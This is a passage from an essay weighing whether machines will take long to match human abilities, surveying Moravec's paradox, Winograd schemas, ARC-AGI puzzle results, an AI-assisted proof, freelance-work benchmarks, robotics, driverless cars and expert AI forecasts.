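Some abilities will take machines much longer, but how distinctively human an ability seems has been a poor guide to which ones. Within a few years of becoming fluent in language, machines could help prove famous theorems and could solve puzzles without being told the rules. They are still worse than people at most physical work and at carrying out long projects unsupervised. Nobody knows how to measure progress toward having feelings.

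The second half of the argument from language is the forecast that machines will take a very long time to acquire other human qualities. That forecast could still be right, so we have to check it one quality at a time.

### Movement before language

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made us superb at both, and we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it feels hard only because we aren't yet very good at it.

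In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) made the same argument from the timeline of evolution. He dated the first fish to about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. If the time since the first fish were a single year, humans would arrive on 30 December and writing in the last five minutes of New Year's Eve. Brooks inferred that language and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can move around a changing world and sense enough of it to survive.

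He also thought that engineers had to build those abilities in the same order. He rejected the objection that symbols might be evolution's key invention, which would let AI researchers skip the early stages and start with symbols. His reason was that robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots that reacted directly to their sensors. One of his own reactive robots, Allen, scurried out of people's way without any plan by treating every sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, four times as strong at half the distance. He wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest".

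Fluent chatbots arrived before robots that could do housework, which fits the view that movement is harder than language. But the early models behind those chatbots had learnt from text alone, so a machine doesn't need to move about before it can become fluent. Brooks could fairly answer that the models depended on text written by people with bodies. That is true, but later machines can use that text too.

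This evolutionary reasoning counts against the argument from language. If Moravec was right, an ability that only humans have is probably recent, and recent abilities should be among the easier ones to build. Sceptics drew the opposite conclusion, taking the fact that only humans have language as a sign that it would be hard to build. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, applies Moravec's reasoning to chatbots and finds it unsurprising that they came before autonomous robots.

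Erdil doesn't think an ability's age is enough to explain its difficulty, though. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to record. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each come to less than one gigabyte. The genome therefore can't specify each connection, so evolution must mostly have shaped how the brain learns. Erdil expects machines to take longer to match human abilities where evolution had both a long time and strong selection to improve that learning, and less time where they can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. On this basis he predicted that the abstract parts of mathematics, programming and digital art would come early, and plumbing, car repair and surgery late.

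The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox has no predictive power. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he points out that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading a lost script. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting, so they talk about the rest. Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of the four possible kinds. We couldn't then predict how hard a task is for computers from how hard it is for people. But if we ignored the two uninteresting kinds, every remaining task would be easy for one and hard for the other.

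He adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until neural networks rapidly improved at recognising objects in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance predate Moravec's book. The same could happen with robots, so anyone who relies on robotics staying hard may be unprepared.

Narayanan is right that the sample is biased. This criticism applies less to Erdil's version than to Moravec's, because Erdil named particular kinds of work before the results were known. Results in mathematics and programming have so far matched his predictions, but a few correct predictions over two years are weak evidence for a theory about half a billion years of evolution.

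### Common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. It uses pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other, and no rule of grammar determines which. The reader has to know that large things don't fit inside smaller ones, and people use the same knowledge to understand Bar-Hillel's box in the pen.

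For several years no program did better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first program to beat chance scored 57.1 per cent in 2018. In 2019 a language model called RoBERTa, with extra training on similar problems, scored 90.1 per cent, about as well as people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, declared the contest over.

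The test was easier than it looked, because a program can often exploit weaknesses in the questions. For instance, if a sentence says that an elephant wouldn't fit in a car because "it" was too big, a program can choose the elephant merely because people often call elephants big. So the 2019 score didn't prove that models had common sense, and they kept making mistakes that a sensible child wouldn't.

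Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Subtracting the five small ones gives 185, which is wrong because their size doesn't affect the count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

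Those models are now old, and one type of mistake can disappear while others remain. Common sense covers so many small facts that no list of questions can prove a machine has it. Machines went from guessing to near-human scores on the standard test in about a year, but the test had never covered most of what people mean by common sense.

### Puzzles without instructions

Many people also doubt that machines can handle anything truly unfamiliar. The AI researcher François Chollet has worked on this question since 2019, when he introduced a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle showed a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The best program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent. A harder version followed in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a top score of 3 per cent that May, which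 it treats as no better than noise.

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as door keys, so the games test very little that a model could have read about.

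Human testers could solve every game. Scores depend on how many moves a player makes compared with people, which penalises a program that blindly tries everything. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

| Model | Reported in | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the launch tests | March 2026 | below 1 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 7.8 | – |
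| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79 | – |

The scores are percentages. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the scores for Sol and Opus, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard set-up in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

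The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the standard set-up.

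People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted set-up seems closer to the conditions people played under. But it suits one company's models, so the standard set-up is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

With either set-up, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as compact logical statements in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Sceptics had doubted that machines could do this. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Such skill does not require the largest companies' computers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open model without internet access on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, following a routine that people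 had designed.

The scoring does favor machines in one respect, because it counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. Unlike many real-life problems, the games also wait for the player, start with an easy level and always have a solution. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of general AI, and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

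### Original mathematics and paid work

In the 2017 interviews, IBM's Ruchir Puri listed ingenuity and innovation among the qualities machines might lack for a long time. Mathematics is a good test of both, because a proof is either valid or not, and nobody can find a new one by copying.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because they worked together, the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But mathematicians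 had been trying for 167 years without such help, and it's hard to describe Claude's contribution without a word like ingenuity.

Computers can check mathematical proofs, unlike most other work, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it only when it succeeds. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such checks is what limits machines in law, where no program can instantly and accurately tell a good argument from a bad one. Marcus likewise expected the new models to do best where answers are easy to verify.

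Freelance work is a better test of that limit. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable in November 2026. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

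A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines would take a very long time to acquire practical skills, although most projects would still disappoint a client.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

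The models' faults are more informative than their scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A junior researcher with these habits would need a lot of supervision, however much mathematics they knew. Epoch based the tasks on work it needed done, which makes them harder to prepare for than a published test, but it is only one employer and its standards may be unusually high.

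### Why good scores can mislead

Mitchell calls this mixture of strong and weak performance "jagged intelligence". We can safely assume that a person who can do advanced mathematics can also do simple sums, but she argues that a model's skill at one task is a much poorer guide to its skill at another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly complained in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

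She blames several faults in the tests:

- **Familiar questions.** GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems.
- **Right answers for wrong reasons.** A network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the malignant ones.
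- **Tests made for people.** A bar exam assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet.

She also objects that tests measure separate tasks, whereas a job requires someone to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt when circumstances change. A little arithmetic supports her. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, each of which goes right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that the whole project goes right is

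$$P=p^{\,n}$$

If a project has 20 independent steps and a worker succeeds at each 96 per cent of the time, the chance of completing them all is only about 44 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. A worker who does excellent work on single tasks can therefore be poor at whole projects, and a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference. Noticing and correcting mistakes also improves the odds, so it matters that Epoch's models stopped at their first attempts.

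Mitchell traces the unevenness to how models learn. People explore the world with their bodies, want things and care what happens, while a language model predicts text and has no desires of its own. This may be right, but gaps in the training data could also produce the unevenness. If models that had learnt by controlling robots made fewer bizarre mistakes on unrelated tasks than otherwise similar models that hadn't, that would be good evidence for her view.

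### Hands and wheels

Moravec and Brooks expected physical skill to take machines the longest, and machines have made real but narrower progress there. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (2026) described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. At that rate, the robot would fail 40 times in a shift of 1,000 parts, and somebody would have to deal with each failure. The trial was a proof of concept on one kind of job.

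General-purpose language models can also control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Brooks's programme was supposed to proceed from movement to language, whereas these models started with language. A simulator is more forgiving than a real kitchen, though, where a dropped kettle could injure someone.

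Driverless cars show how long the last stage can take. Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Narayanan notes. Its cars now give over half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

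A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers on average and still do something that few of them would do. Regulators and passengers care about both, so good average performance may not be enough to get a machine into general use.

### Feeling and consciousness

All the abilities discussed so far have some kind of score, however flawed. But philosophers and scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine has feelings or is conscious, so we can't measure progress on these from one year to the next.

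Words such as "empathy" cover two things. One is recognising what someone feels and responding well, which researchers can test by asking the person or by marking answers to questions about a story. The other is feeling something oneself. A machine could rapidly get better at comforting the bereaved without bringing researchers any closer to knowing whether it feels anything.

Asking a machine whether it has feelings doesn't help much, because its answer may only repeat descriptions of pain and grief from its training text, and developers can train it to say that it has no feelings. Exam questions that a model has already seen in training raise a similar problem, but examiners can replace those with new ones, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent test for feelings.

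Nobody has established how ability in mathematics or robotics relates to feeling, so the speed of progress in those fields isn't evidence about whether or when machines will be conscious. Machine consciousness may be a very long way off, computers may never be conscious, or some may already be. As with meaning, a lack of feeling would delay general AI only if some intellectual task requires feeling.

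### Moving the goalposts

Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Chess was once a mark of intelligence, then conversation, then common sense, and whenever a machine succeeded, someone said the test had never really counted. The history of Chollet's puzzles can look like this too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limits revealed by progress on the previous one. The ARC Prize Foundation itself calls the gap between machines and people "definitionally a moving target".

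But people can discover that a test measures less than they thought. The machines that beat chess grandmasters could do nothing else, though many people had expected such a machine to be clever in general. Researchers found that word associations gave away some of the answers to Winograd schemas. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 wrote down the correct colours for the numbers in an earlier ARC puzzle, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour, or that it was taking an ARC test. It had evidently seen many such puzzles in training.

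In each case, the critics had found a specific shortcut or something the machine couldn't do, which is a legitimate reason to change a test. But the fact that a machine has done a task isn't enough to show that the task never required intelligence. Sceptics can avoid the suspicion that they are reasoning this way by saying in advance what would count as intelligence. Marcus came close to this when he predicted that machines would have trouble with open-ended work. Two months later, Epoch's results supported his prediction, while the Remote Labor Index showed machines succeeding at such work far more often than before.

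Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on Chollet's games, partly because the standard set-up discarded its earlier reasoning. The test measured less than it seemed to, so the score doesn't prove that machines can't adapt, just as a perfect score wouldn't prove that general AI had been achieved.

Sceptics also sometimes change their minds without changing their criteria. Pixel Magazine reported in September that Chollet had found progress twice as fast as he expected and had brought forward his forecast for general AI.

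### Forecasts, good and bad

Optimistic predictions about AI have a long record of failure. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously do better within five years. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since Hinton spoke. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do, and the twelve months are nearly over.

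Confident sceptics have done no better, as Bar-Hillel's forecast about translation and Landgrebe and Smith's about dialogue have shown. The two kinds of error seem to differ. Optimists have tended to assume that a machine which can do a task will soon do the job, and sceptics that a machine which can't do a task now will not learn it for a very long time. (I would not lean hard on a pattern drawn from so few cases.)

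Today's experts expect the most demanding milestones to take a long time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

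These dates, from people who follow the subject closely, are the best support for the forecast that general AI is far off. But the milestone requires a machine to beat the top tenth in every profession, which is well beyond general AI as most people define it. The panel also answered in April and May, before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the latest results on freelance work. And a median of 2050 means about half the experts answered 2050 or earlier.

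Extrapolating from the recent results is no safer. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent to about 41 per cent in 13 months, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Those two measurements are compatible with three different forecasts. If the odds grew by the same factor over another 13 months, the best agent would reach about 95 per cent. If it instead gained the same number of percentage points again, it would reach about 80 per cent. If the remaining projects need the kind of judgement Epoch found missing, it might stall not far above its current rate.
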